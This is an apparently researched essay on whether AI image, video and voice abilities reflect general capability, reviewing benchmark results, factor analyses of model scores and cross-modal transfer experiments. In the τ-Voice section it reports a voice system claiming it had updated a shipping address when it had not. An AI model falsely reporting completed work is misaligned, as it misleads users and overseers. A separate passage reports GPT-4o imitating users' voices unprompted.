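| Strict score, % | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5 with rewritten prompts | GPT-6 Astra, by program |
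|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 41.5 | 30.4 | 62.2 | 65.4 |
| Unstated calculation | 38.1 | 6.5 | 55.8 | 58.4 |
| Counting and measuring | 17.1 | 13.2 | 24.3 | 40.8 |
| Space and perspective | 11.2 | 18.4 | 12.5 | 26.7 |
| World knowledge | 10.5 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 27.5 |
| All nine categories | 23.9 | 14.9 | 33.0 | 40.5 |

Rewriting the prompts raised the score for unstated calculation from 6.5% to 55.8% without any change to the image model. GPT-Image-2.5 could draw the dice but couldn't work out which ones were needed. A weaker rewriting model made almost no difference overall, so the gain seems to depend more on good reasoning than on longer prompts. Rewriting didn't help with space and perspective, perhaps because layouts are hard to describe in words.

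GPT-6 Astra did best, although its pictures were less attractive. A program can count to 23 exactly. Astra could also look things up online, which must have helped with prompts about current facts.

*KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests unstated knowledge more directly. One prompt is for a convex lens focusing parallel rays of light, which a model can draw correctly only if it bends the rays the right way. The main test has 1,622 prompts on 240 points of knowledge, and a picture passes only if it meets every requirement on a checklist. The models usually drew the right objects but did worse on the relations between them and on labels, arrows and formulas. Midjourney V7 made some of the best-looking pictures but was among the least accurate models. A model from Kling, the company that ran the study, was also among the least accurate, so there is little reason to suspect the test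 of favouring the company's own models.

Yu and colleagues then rewrote 240 prompts to spell out the facts. The pass rate rose from 27.1% to 40.8%. Among prompts that had relied on the model to recall an unstated fact, it doubled from 33.3% to 66.7%. Some of the original failures were therefore failures to use knowledge. But most of the rewritten prompts still produced a wrong picture, so drawing what a prompt plainly describes is also a problem.

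In other tests, the system edits a picture it is given. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 58 approaches on 1,000 editing tasks in which the system has to infer what should change. The best, a version of GPT-Image-2.5, got 56.6% right. Recent models made convincing edits and kept the rest of the picture consistent, but they often made the wrong change, especially in logic puzzles and in tasks with several rounds of editing. *SolveEdit* (2026) reports a similar top score of 57.0% for the slightly older GPT-Image-2, which also tended to damage parts of the picture it should have left alone.

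Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking in Pictures*, removed the verbal description. Their 2,000 puzzles include mazes, visual analogies and grids with a missing square, and the system has to work out the rule from the images and draw the answer. Nano Banana Pro, also called Gemini 3 Pro Image, scored 64.6 out of 100. In a pilot with 66 of the puzzles, people got 92.9% right. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models were also scored on appearance. In principle, an attractive picture with entirely wrong reasoning could earn up to 35 points.

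Liu and colleagues also tested whether the models failed at solving the puzzles or at drawing the answers, by giving four systems 200 of the puzzles in several forms. Between 4.5% and 9.9% of the time, a system could state the answer in words and could draw it when told what it was, but got it wrong when it had to go straight from puzzle to picture. A person who knew the answer and could draw it would rarely fail like that. A system that can solve a puzzle in words won't necessarily use that ability when it draws.

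BAGEL, an open model that both interprets and generates images, is another example. In *FoLA* (2026), BAGEL's image-reading half checked 233 faulty pictures from a version of the same model. It caught the fault in 48.1% of them and rarely flagged anything correct. Turning up the guidance fixed only 1.8% of the faults it caught, because they required rearranging the scene, not sharpening the image.

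Letting a system act on such checks helps a great deal. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander suggested that the remaining errors would go away once AI could draw, compare the result with the prompt and continue. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) describes a system along these lines, in which a small vision-language model directs an image generator and revises its work. The system scores 98.4% on GenEval, compared with 74.0% for the generator alone.

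Image generators are still poor at showing their reasoning. In *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026), models had to write out the solution to a problem inside an image. GPT-Image-2 did best among the image models but was well behind GPT-5.2, which answered in ordinary text.

These results will soon be out of date. GPT-Image-1 had a strict score of 5.2% on the GenOlympiad prompts, about a third of GPT-Image-2.5's score. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced a newer system in November, too late for any of these tests, and reported that people make 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's products. Marcus's prediction about the end of 2027 looks likely to hold if the prompts can be as hard as those of Hu and colleagues, but it is less certain if the failures have to be ones that anyone could find in a few minutes.

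### Do video models learn how the world works?

A stronger claim is that a model has to learn how the world works to predict pictures well, and especially to predict video. A model can better continue a film of a falling cup if it has learned that cups fall and that some break.

The best-known evidence comes from a Google DeepMind study of September 2025, *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. The researchers gave the video generator Veo 3 a starting image and a written instruction. It could outline objects, detect edges, edit pictures and solve simple mazes, although Google hadn't built it for any of those tasks. Veo 3 solved 78% of small mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for its predecessor.

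This is much better evidence of generality than a voice clone, because one model did many different things that nobody had designed it to do. The maze score is less impressive than it sounds, because a system with a one-in-seven chance of success on each try would also solve about 78% within ten tries. Outsiders also can't inspect the training data, so they can't tell how many films of people solving mazes were in it.

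Tests of physics have been less encouraging. Earlier in 2025, some of the same researchers published Physics-IQ, a test that gives a model the start of a real video, such as one of colliding objects or flowing liquids, and compares the model's continuation with what actually happened. The models did poorly, and those that made the most realistic videos were not the most accurate. They were older than Veo 3, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

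Liu and colleagues found the same gap between looks and accuracy when they tested two open video generators on their puzzles, treating the last frame as the answer. On two of the four automatic measures of visual similarity, those frames were closer to the correct answers than the pictures from any image model. Yet the generators scored only 20.7 and 21.6 out of 100 for accuracy. Similarity and accuracy differed partly because a maze with the wrong path looks almost the same as one with the right path. Neither generator is as capable as Veo 3, so the result is stronger evidence about the similarity measures than about video models in general.

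Still pictures can fail at physics too, often because the model reproduces what is common in its training data. Watches in advertisements nearly always show ten past ten, and in June 2025 Marcus found that Imagen 4 was very bad at drawing any other time. The reader who had tested Marcus's examples asked Anthropic's Claude to write code to draw a watch showing 3:20, and the result was nearly perfect. Claude had the knowledge to place the hands, and writing code let it use that knowledge.

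Something similar happened with the GenOlympiad prompts on physical consistency, such as one about where jets of water from different heights should land. GPT-Image-2.5 met every condition in 8.1% of these prompts, slightly below a small open model that it easily beat overall. Its score rose to 25.0% when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.7% by writing programs to draw the images itself. All of these scores are low, but the two highest depended on a language model working out the physics before anything was drawn.

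## Do AI systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at others?

GPT-6 Astra did best on the GenOlympiad pictures partly because it could also reason, count and write programs. If AI skills generally go together like this, success at one task suggests untested abilities at others, and even voice cloning might be evidence about a system's reasoning. Otherwise, it shows little beyond the ability to clone voices.

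Human abilities are correlated. People with large vocabularies, for example, tend to do better than average on spatial puzzles and memory tests, which is one reason it feels natural to infer broader ability from a single performance. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) give 0.45 to 0.50 as the typical correlation between two tests of human ability. They found an average correlation of 0.73 between 12 tests taken by 591 language models.

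### How to measure whether skills go together

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they move in perfect step, 0 if one doesn't help predict the other, and −1 if they move in perfect step but in opposite directions. The five models in this table and their scores are invented.

| Model | Maths | History | Voice cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 40 |
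| B | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| C | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| D | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| E | 60 | 80 | 50 |

The average is 40 for maths and 60 for history. To get the correlation, take each model's distance from the average on both tests, multiply the two distances, add up the results, and divide by a number that keeps the answer between −1 and 1:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}} = \frac{400+100+0+0+400}{1000} = 0.9$$

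The same calculation gives 0 for maths and voice cloning, and 0.1 for history and voice cloning. Someone who knew only that model E was the best at maths could safely predict that it was good at history, but not how well it cloned voices.

With dozens of tests there are too many pairs to inspect, so researchers look for a single number per model that summarises all its scores. Principal component analysis puts the tests on a common scale and finds the weighted total that captures the most variation between models. This total, called the first component, captures 95% of the variation for maths and history alone. Adding voice cloning cuts that to 64%, and voice cloning gets a weight of only 0.08, compared with about 0.7 for each of the others. A second component, almost entirely voice cloning, captures another 33%. The percentage captured by the first component therefore depends heavily on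 which tests researchers include.

Factor analysis is similar, but it separates what a test shares with other tests from what is peculiar to it. In its simplest form:

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *z* is model *i*'s score on test *j*, *g* is the model's level on a general factor, and ε is everything specific to that test. The loading, λ, is how strongly the test depends on the general factor. If the formula is right, two tests with loadings of 0.8 should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor in human intelligence in 1904, and researchers have since reported one in dogs, orangutans and mice.

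As with the mice, a general factor describes how individuals rank, not how capable they are. If every model in the table scored a tenth as much, the correlations would stay the same. Gignac has proposed using "artificial general intelligence" for this pattern of correlations rather than for human-level ability. By that definition, a collection of weak models could have it. In their study of 591 models, Ilić and Gignac chose the more cautious name "artificial general ability".

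### One factor, three or eight?

The 12 tests included school mathematics, law and ethics, health, history passages and common-sense sentence completion. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, from 0.35 to 0.99, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in studies of people. If the scores followed a bell curve, a model that beat 84% of the other models on one test would have about an 86% chance of being above average on another, compared with about 70% for a person who did equally well against other people.

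Some of that difference comes from the tests. The three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with one another, so they were practically the same test, and none of the 12 tests measured spatial ability. Many of the 12 were also very long, which reduces the effect of luck and so raises correlations. For the six shortest, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still higher than the human figure.

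The models in that study were mostly small, and all are now old. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026, when 96 configurations had scores on all twelve of the tests it studied. A configuration is one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. The tests ranged from graduate-level science to banking customer service and paid professional work. Every correlation was again positive, with an average of 0.79, and the first component captured 79.4% of the variation. The four tests of practical work correlated nearly as strongly with the academic tests as with one another.

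Other researchers have found more than one factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) identified three in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension, and predicting the next piece of text. The sample was small and the statistical fit was somewhat poor. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting ordinary text, so a change that improves one skill can weaken another. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) identified eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks, including long-document comprehension and social and ethical judgment.

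These results conflict less than they seem to, because the number of factors depends on the rule for deciding how many to keep. Zhu kept only factors larger than would be expected from random data, which left one. Another common criterion would have kept four from the same scores. Maimon and colleagues used a looser rule than Zhu's and don't claim that eight is the only correct number. Several factors can also fall under a general one, as they do in theories of human intelligence. In the 2023 study, the reasoning and comprehension factors correlated at 0.51.

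| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | Three |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | One general, one smaller |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | not given | Eight |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | One |

For most purposes the extra factors add little. Zhu hid each practical-work test in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. With a different family of prediction methods, the average did better.

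There is weak evidence that newer models are becoming more specialised. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that, across four tests, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% once reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The 64% figure is based on only four models. Zhu's 79.4% comes from different tests, so it doesn't rule out the decline, but it gives no sign that the general factor has since disappeared.

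### Why the scores might rise together

AI systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but this doesn't show that improving one skill improves the rest. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at apparently unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the skills are separate and each needs its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. The correlation would then be like the one between good roads and good hospitals, which tend to be found in the same countries because money pays for both, though resurfacing a road doesn't improve a hospital.

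A surprising new feat would be good evidence of untested skills only in the deep world, because in the contingent world it would mainly be evidence of what the developer had been working on.

The analysis also contains weak evidence for the contingent world. Its first component captured about half the variation in the data. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, contrasted computer-based office tasks and similar agent work with visual tests and extremely hard mathematics. A colleague of the author saw the list and said "it's Claude". Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its Claude models of the time were strong at agent work but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. That imbalance would be hard to explain if a single ability determined performance on every task.

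A third explanation is that the general factor mostly reflects how large or new a model is. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size. Zhu reports that when Kearns adjusted for size, the average correlation on another leaderboard fell from 0.64 to 0.48. That is a substantial fall, but the remaining correlation is about as strong as psychologists find between human abilities. Size was also a weaker guide in the study of 591 models, accounting for roughly a third of the variation in general ability.

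Companies no longer publish the size of most leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release dates accounted for about half the variation in the first factor. Removing the date trend cut that factor's share of the tests' common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error includes no change. Counting each model once, instead of once per setting, gave a larger fall of 24 percentage points.

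Epoch AI also warns that scores on different tests will correlate almost automatically when the models span many years. Its data on METR's time horizons, for example, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and nearly any test would rank those two models in the same order.

Newer models really are better, so whether to remove the effect of release date depends on the question. A company choosing between two models released in the same month needs to know how strongly abilities correlate once that effect is removed. Someone using a demonstration to judge the state of the whole field may care about the trend itself. But if a feat is informative only because it shows that a model is recent, that person could learn the same thing from the model's release date.

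The correlations are harder to interpret because, as Krakauer points out, companies train their models with known benchmarks in mind, a feedback loop that human intelligence testing lacks. An experiment by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, suggests that uneven preparation weakens these correlations rather than creating them. They gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it. The rankings then agreed much better from one benchmark to another. Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting table of scores as "essentially rank one", meaning that one number for each model and one for each test were almost enough to reproduce the whole table.

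*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar effect, using a method that needs only one sample question and no separate training data. Two tests of mathematical problem-solving ranked the same models quite differently at first, but the rankings were much more alike after the models had practised.

This is the best evidence here for something that models share across tasks, but it doesn't show what that is. Larger models might benefit more from any kind of practice, in which case the single number could again reflect size. The extra training also came after each developer had finished its own, so it couldn't undo the effects of some companies investing more than others for years.

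A general factor also does not have to correspond to any single thing inside a model. Krakauer separates the statistical pattern from the claim that one ability causes it. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern could arise if each test drew on many small processes and different tests happened to share some of them. In language models, these processes could include reading English, following instructions and giving answers in the right format. A model that is bad at any of these will lose marks on both a law exam and a physics exam.

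### Do the tests measure what their names suggest?

High correlations between "reasoning" and "knowledge" scores could mean that models good at one are good at the other, or that the two sets of tests measure the same thing under different names. Deciding between these explanations requires checking the tests' construct validity, which is how well each test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

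GSM8K is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning by having models answer school word problems. A model gets a mark when its answer exactly matches the right one. But it may get the mark because it saw the question in training, or miss it because it reasoned correctly and gave the answer in the wrong format. Jo and Wilson (2026) therefore argue in *Position* that a score is an inference about a capability, not a direct measurement of it, and that testers should state the theory behind the inference.

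Few AI benchmarks come with thorough evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% came with any such evidence, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. One of the review's examples is AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is a poor guide to how a model would handle awkward numbers.

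In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked whether benchmarks labelled as testing the same ability rank models similarly. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which were usable in the main analysis. If the labels were accurate, two tests of reasoning should rank models more similarly than a test of reasoning and a test of knowledge. But tests of different abilities often agreed about as well as tests of the same ability, with summarisation as the exception. This held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

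Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, scores on two tests tended to agree more when the tests shared a scoring format than when they measured the same ability. This effect was strongest when another language model did the marking.

BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, is probably mislabeled. It asks questions such as which of two people, a man and a woman who go to the gym together, is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may pick the man, but so may an unbiased model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, so a company could improve its model's BBQ accuracy just by making the model better at reasoning.

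Desai and colleagues also found that models better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones. Positive correlations are common among tests of ability, but giving the same models two different tests doesn't guarantee one.

A correlation of 0.79 among twelve tests is weaker evidence that AI systems good at one thing are good at others if some of the tests are nearly identical. It is good evidence that a model with a high score on one written exam will do well on another, but much poorer evidence about skills that exams don't cover.

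### Where voices and pictures fit

All these studies deal with language models, and mostly with text. Ilić and Gignac used only written tests, and Bean and colleagues excluded benchmarks that need audio or video. Zhu's leaderboard had one test that used pictures, MMMU-Pro, but Zhu left it out of the main analysis because including it would have cut the sample from 96 configurations to 66 at most. That test also measures how well a model understands pictures, not how well it makes them. None of the studies scored speech or image generators alongside reasoning models.

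The average of 0.79 therefore can't be extended to voice cloning, because the real studies have not yet included it. In the invented table, maths and history looked like a single ability until voice cloning was added. The closest real evidence comes from the visual tests in Epoch AI's second component, which fell in the opposite direction from agent work. This is a small reason to expect sight and sound to fit the general factor less neatly than text does.

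Adding the column for voice cloning would be difficult. VALL-E can't take a mathematics test. If researchers gave it zero and included fifty similar systems, they would find that systems good at cloning tend to be bad at mathematics, but only because of the systems they had chosen. If they studied only general-purpose models, some low cloning scores would reflect company policy as much as ability. GPT-Live-1, for example, doesn't imitate strangers because OpenAI decided that it shouldn't.

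A fairer study would take a few dozen general-purpose models that produce their own speech and pictures, and ask people to judge the results. It would then adjust for release date and measure how strongly each skill depends on the general factor. Picture accuracy would probably depend on that factor quite strongly, given how much a capable language model helped with the GenOlympiad prompts.

Copying a voice well probably doesn't depend much on other skills. OmniVoice, a small speech model, can do it with almost no mathematics or general knowledge, so a convincing voice is a poor reason to expect those skills from a system.

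Speech and reasoning have both improved greatly since January 2023, so they would show a very high correlation. This again reflects their shared trend over time. To find out whether progress in one causes progress in the other, researchers need to train a model on one skill and then test it on the other.

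## Does learning to speak or draw make a model better at anything else?

In most experiments, training on text makes a model better at speaking and drawing, but training it to speak or draw does little for its other abilities. Some drawing exercises do help it interpret pictures. Researchers call an improvement on one task caused by training on another "transfer".

### One recipe for text, sound and pictures

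Most of today's language, speech and image models use a transformer, a neural network that turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. For each token, the attention part calculates how relevant the other tokens are and mixes in information from them. The feed-forward part then processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the network gives a probability for every possible next token. The design isn't specific to words, so the tokens can also be codes for sound, as in VALL-E, or pieces of a picture.

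Pictures often call for a variation. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained a single transformer to predict the next token of text and to remove noise from images, much as diffusion does. Training reduced a combined error:

$$L = \lambda_{\text{text}}\,L_{\text{text}} + \lambda_{\text{image}}\,L_{\text{image}}$$

The text error is large when the model gives a low probability to the token that came next. The image error is large when the model misjudges how to turn noise into the picture. The researchers added the text error to three times the image error. Both errors affect how training adjusts any weight that handles both text and images, which is how learning one can help or harm the other.

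This recipe's success shows that one kind of network can learn very different things. But each network learns only from its own training data, so a system built this way can still be as narrow as VALL-E.

The recipe also works better with some specialised parts. When Tong and colleagues gave text and images separate feed-forward parts, the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, fell from 15.93 to 15.13, and its score for following picture prompts rose from 0.45 to 0.47.

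### A general model that cloned voices by accident

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes GPT-4o as a single network that accepts text, sound, images and video and produces text, sound and images. During testing, it occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked to. OpenAI didn't explain why, but the user's speech was part of the model's input, and the model may have continued it in the same voice, as VALL-E does when it clones a voice on purpose.

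OpenAI treated the imitation as a hazard. It trained GPT-4o to use preset voices made with actors and added a separate program that stops the audio if the voice changes. In OpenAI's tests in English, this program caught every meaningful deviation, and 96% of its alarms were correct.

So voice cloning, which needed a purpose-built system in January 2023, was an unwanted side effect of a general model by August 2024. This is good evidence that general models can learn narrow skills once their training covers the same material, but not that voice cloning helped make the model general.

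Current systems do much more. According to the *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 4 Live and xAI's Grok Voice 3.0 correctly answer more than 98% of a set of spoken reasoning questions and complete over 70% of a set of simulated customer-service calls. *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2026) lists several models, including BAGEL and Show-o2, that can both interpret and generate images. Given a few frames from a moving camera and a command such as "get out of the shadow!", Tong and colleagues' model could generate the frames that might follow.

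A product that talks well may still use partly separate components for speaking and thinking. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a "Talker" that produces speech, works alongside a "Thinker", and was trained in four stages of its own. GPT-Live-1 passes harder questions to a separate model. An impressive conversation with either system is therefore poor evidence that learning to speak improved its reasoning.

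### Learning to see and learning to draw

To test transfer directly, Han, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, trained models with 2.3 billion weights on 50 billion tokens of one kind of material, added up to 200 billion tokens of another kind, and measured how performance on the first kind changed.

| Extra training | Language | Interpreting pictures | Drawing |
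|---|---|---|---|
| Text | | Better | Better |
| Interpreting pictures | Slightly worse | | Better |
| Drawing | Little change | Little change | |

Training on text helped the models generate pictures even without a prompt, so the benefit can't come only from prompts being in words. It also can't come only from longer training, because models that trained longer on drawing gained little at other tasks.

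To test whether learning to understand a concept helps a model draw it, and vice versa, Han and colleagues made simple computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes and left one concept at a time out of part of the training. In one run, for example, the model read descriptions and answered questions about yellow objects but never practised drawing them. It then drew yellow objects no better than a model that had never been trained on yellow at all. The same was true of shapes, and learning to draw colours or shapes did not help the model understand them either. By contrast, learning to understand size, number and position helped the model draw them, but learning to draw them hardly helped it understand them, apart from a slight gain in counting.

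However, models that had practised drawing a missing colour or shape learned to recognise it faster when the researchers later taught them to. Their average accuracy during this training was 13 to 27 percentage points higher than that of models new to the concept. Han and colleagues suggest that drawing teaches detailed visual features that a model can't use to answer questions until further training connects them to words.

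Ge, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTaskonomy*, got larger gains from drawing by choosing the image tasks carefully. They trained BAGEL on about 50,000 examples of one image task, such as reassembling a shuffled picture or mapping how far away each part of a scene is, and then on 50,000 examples of answering in words. They compared it with a copy trained only on the examples of answering in words, and did this for each of 19 image tasks.

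Reassembling pictures raised accuracy on questions about the order of things in an image by 6.8 percentage points. Mapping distance raised accuracy on questions about distances by up to 3.8 points, and locating objects raised accuracy on counting by 2.5 points. No exercise produced a significant gain in reading text in images. Of the 19 abilities with more than 100 test questions, five improved significantly after at least one exercise. All the comparisons for an ability use the same baseline, so a score that was low by chance could make many exercises look helpful. Averaging over three runs reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

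The order of training mattered too. In a smaller experiment with two puzzles, adding drawing examples steadily improved results when the model trained on them first, but not when the researchers mixed them with worded examples from the start. On one puzzle, 100,000 drawing examples and 1,000 worded ones worked about as well as 10,000 worded ones alone. The drawing practice did transfer, but inefficiently, since it took about eleven drawing examples to replace each worded one.

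This may explain why Han and colleagues, who mixed drawing in with everything else, saw so little benefit from it. But they also found that training on text and pictures together from early on worked better than training on them in sequence. The best order may depend on whether a developer is building a model from scratch or adding a skill to a finished one. The exercises also differed, since a model that has to reassemble a picture or map the distances in it is analysing an image it was given, which has little in common with drawing one from a prompt.

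Results from other studies are also mixed. *Generation Enhances Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models via Multi-Representation Generation* (2026) reports better understanding after training models to map the depth and regions of an image. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) compares more than 30 models and finds that those that also generate images usually do worse on standard tests of understanding than the models they were built from. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) describes earlier work on "modal aphasia", in which a model learns to reproduce an image accurately but can't reliably describe it from memory.

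Training a model on one task doesn't necessarily improve it at another, even when it uses the same parts of its network for both. Tong and colleagues examined a model with 13.5 billion weights, divided into groups called experts, only some of which process each token. The model used largely the same experts for drawing as for interpreting pictures, with a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer. Yet Han and colleagues found that extra training in drawing did little to improve interpretation.

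### When different kinds of training compete

A network has a limited number of weights, so learning a new skill can also weaken an old one. Han and colleagues measured this by training models on equal amounts of text and images and comparing them with a model trained on the text alone. Perplexity on text (lower is better) rose by 0.075 when they added natural photographs and by 0.052 when they added video, but fell by 0.211 when they added plain coloured backgrounds.

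A blank blue square probably can't teach a model anything about English, so an improvement after mixed training doesn't always mean that useful knowledge has transferred. The changes are also small, all less than 2% if the models had a perplexity of about 15, as similar models did in Tong and colleagues' experiments. Han and colleagues used the same random starting point throughout, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

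Tong and colleagues found even less conflict. They trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other material. On a standard test, the model trained with video had slightly lower (better) perplexity than the text-only model, while the one trained with captioned images had slightly higher perplexity. They suspect the captions caused the increase, because captions are unlike ordinary prose.

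Their clearest case of transfer came from varied data. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about pictures and 80 billion tokens of other data answered such questions better than a model trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. This was true whether the other data was text, captioned images or unlabeled video. The model learned from video by generating frames, so here a kind of drawing practice did help with understanding. Han and colleagues' models had already trained on language before this test, which may have left them less to gain.

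Some evidence also suggests that learning from images can help a model with text. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) reports that training on images from the start improved spatial reasoning on text-only questions. The improvement came from learning to interpret images, not to draw them.

The largest commercial models may behave differently from models of this size. According to *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026), a 2023 study by Aghajanyan and colleagues found that two kinds of data compete in smaller training runs, but the benefits of combining them outweigh the competition beyond a certain scale. Han and colleagues checked their main findings on models with 13.5 billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens, but developers don't publish comparable experiments on their leading models.

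### Speech gains more from text than it gives back

Researchers have run fewer experiments of this kind with sound. *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (2026) compares a model that produces only speech with one that also writes an internal text as it speaks. The second model's text part started from an existing language model. Its speech made much more sense than the first model's, and it came close to larger models trained on far more audio. It started with words and grammar that a model trained only on sound has to learn from recordings.

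Evidence that speech training improves a model's text skills is harder to find. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) describes a model with 3.8 billion weights that trained on 1.67 trillion tokens of speech and text. It remained competitive with similar text models on written tests, which shows that the speech training did little harm but doesn't show that it helped. In *Unlocking Speech-Text Compositional Powers* (2026), blending speech training more strongly into a text model improved its results on speech tasks but worsened its question answering.

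Reasoning learned from text can also carry over to sound and video. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to reason using only written problems raised its scores on questions about sound and video by about two points more than training on sound and video did. However, the model became worse at perceiving sound and video.

None of these experiments isolates voice cloning. A direct test would compare the reasoning of two models that differ only in whether they were trained to clone unfamiliar voices. The results for speech in general give little reason to expect a benefit.

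### The same questions, written and spoken

*Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 voice systems and several text models on 2,931 questions, including competition mathematics, graduate-level science and simple facts, all reworded to make sense aloud. The best text model averaged 54.0% across five subjects, while the best voice system averaged 11.3%. If speaking well and reasoning well were closely linked, fluent voice models should have scored about as well as text models.

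| System | Mathematics | Simple facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime, voice | 6.1% | 27.4% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o, text | 10.4% | 37.5% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5 at low effort, text | 74.8% | 48.3% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5 with a separate model to speak | 59.1% | 31.0% | 27.0% |

Lin and colleagues mainly compare GPT-realtime with GPT-5, which scored 68.7 percentage points higher in mathematics. But GPT-4o, answering in text, solved only 12 of the 115 mathematics problems, while GPT-realtime solved seven. If GPT-realtime is closer to GPT-4o than to GPT-5 in underlying ability, most of the gap comes from comparing a weaker model with a stronger one, and only a little from the voice. The text models could also search the web, which GPT-realtime could not.

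Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of speech, because the commercial systems they compared differ in many ways. They suspect that real-time conversation is part of the problem. A text model can work through a question and discard a bad start before it answers, while a voice model has to begin speaking almost at once and can't delete what it has already said.

The last row of the table shows a test of that idea, in which GPT-5 does the reasoning and a smaller model turns its output into speech. The combination did far better than GPT-realtime in mathematics, but worse than GPT-5 alone. Some of GPT-5's reasoning was lost or garbled in the conversion to speech. On a test of remembering long documents, which required exact wording, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 0.2%.

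*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) used practical tasks instead. A simulated customer calls to return a purchase, change a flight or sort out a phone bill, and the system passes only if it leaves the company's records in the right state. GPT-5 completed 85% of 278 tasks in text. Three voice systems completed 31–51% with clear audio, and 26–38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions.

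The choice of text model matters here too. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, completed 54% of the tasks in text, only three points more than the best voice system with clear audio. On the phone-company tasks it completed 34%, while xAI's voice system completed 58%.

Ray and colleagues also examined 43 failed calls with clear audio, on tasks that text models could do. The voice system made a logical error in 13 and misheard something in ten, often a name or email address the caller had spelled out. The simulated customer was at fault in nine. In a call from the wider sample, the voice system said it had updated a shipping address, but it had not.

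A fairer comparison gives the same model the same questions as text and as audio. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026), four speech models all did worse when they heard a question than when they read it. Newer models have narrowed that gap. On one set of question-answering tasks in *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.561 from transcripts and 0.477 from audio, while the later Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.589 and 0.588. The gap may persist on harder reasoning. In *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026), one model's average gap was only 0.7% on ordinary tests, but the gap grew on reasoning-heavy tasks for every speech model compared. These tests mostly measure the effect of hearing a question instead of reading it, not the effect of having to answer aloud in real time.

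### What would a smaller gap show?

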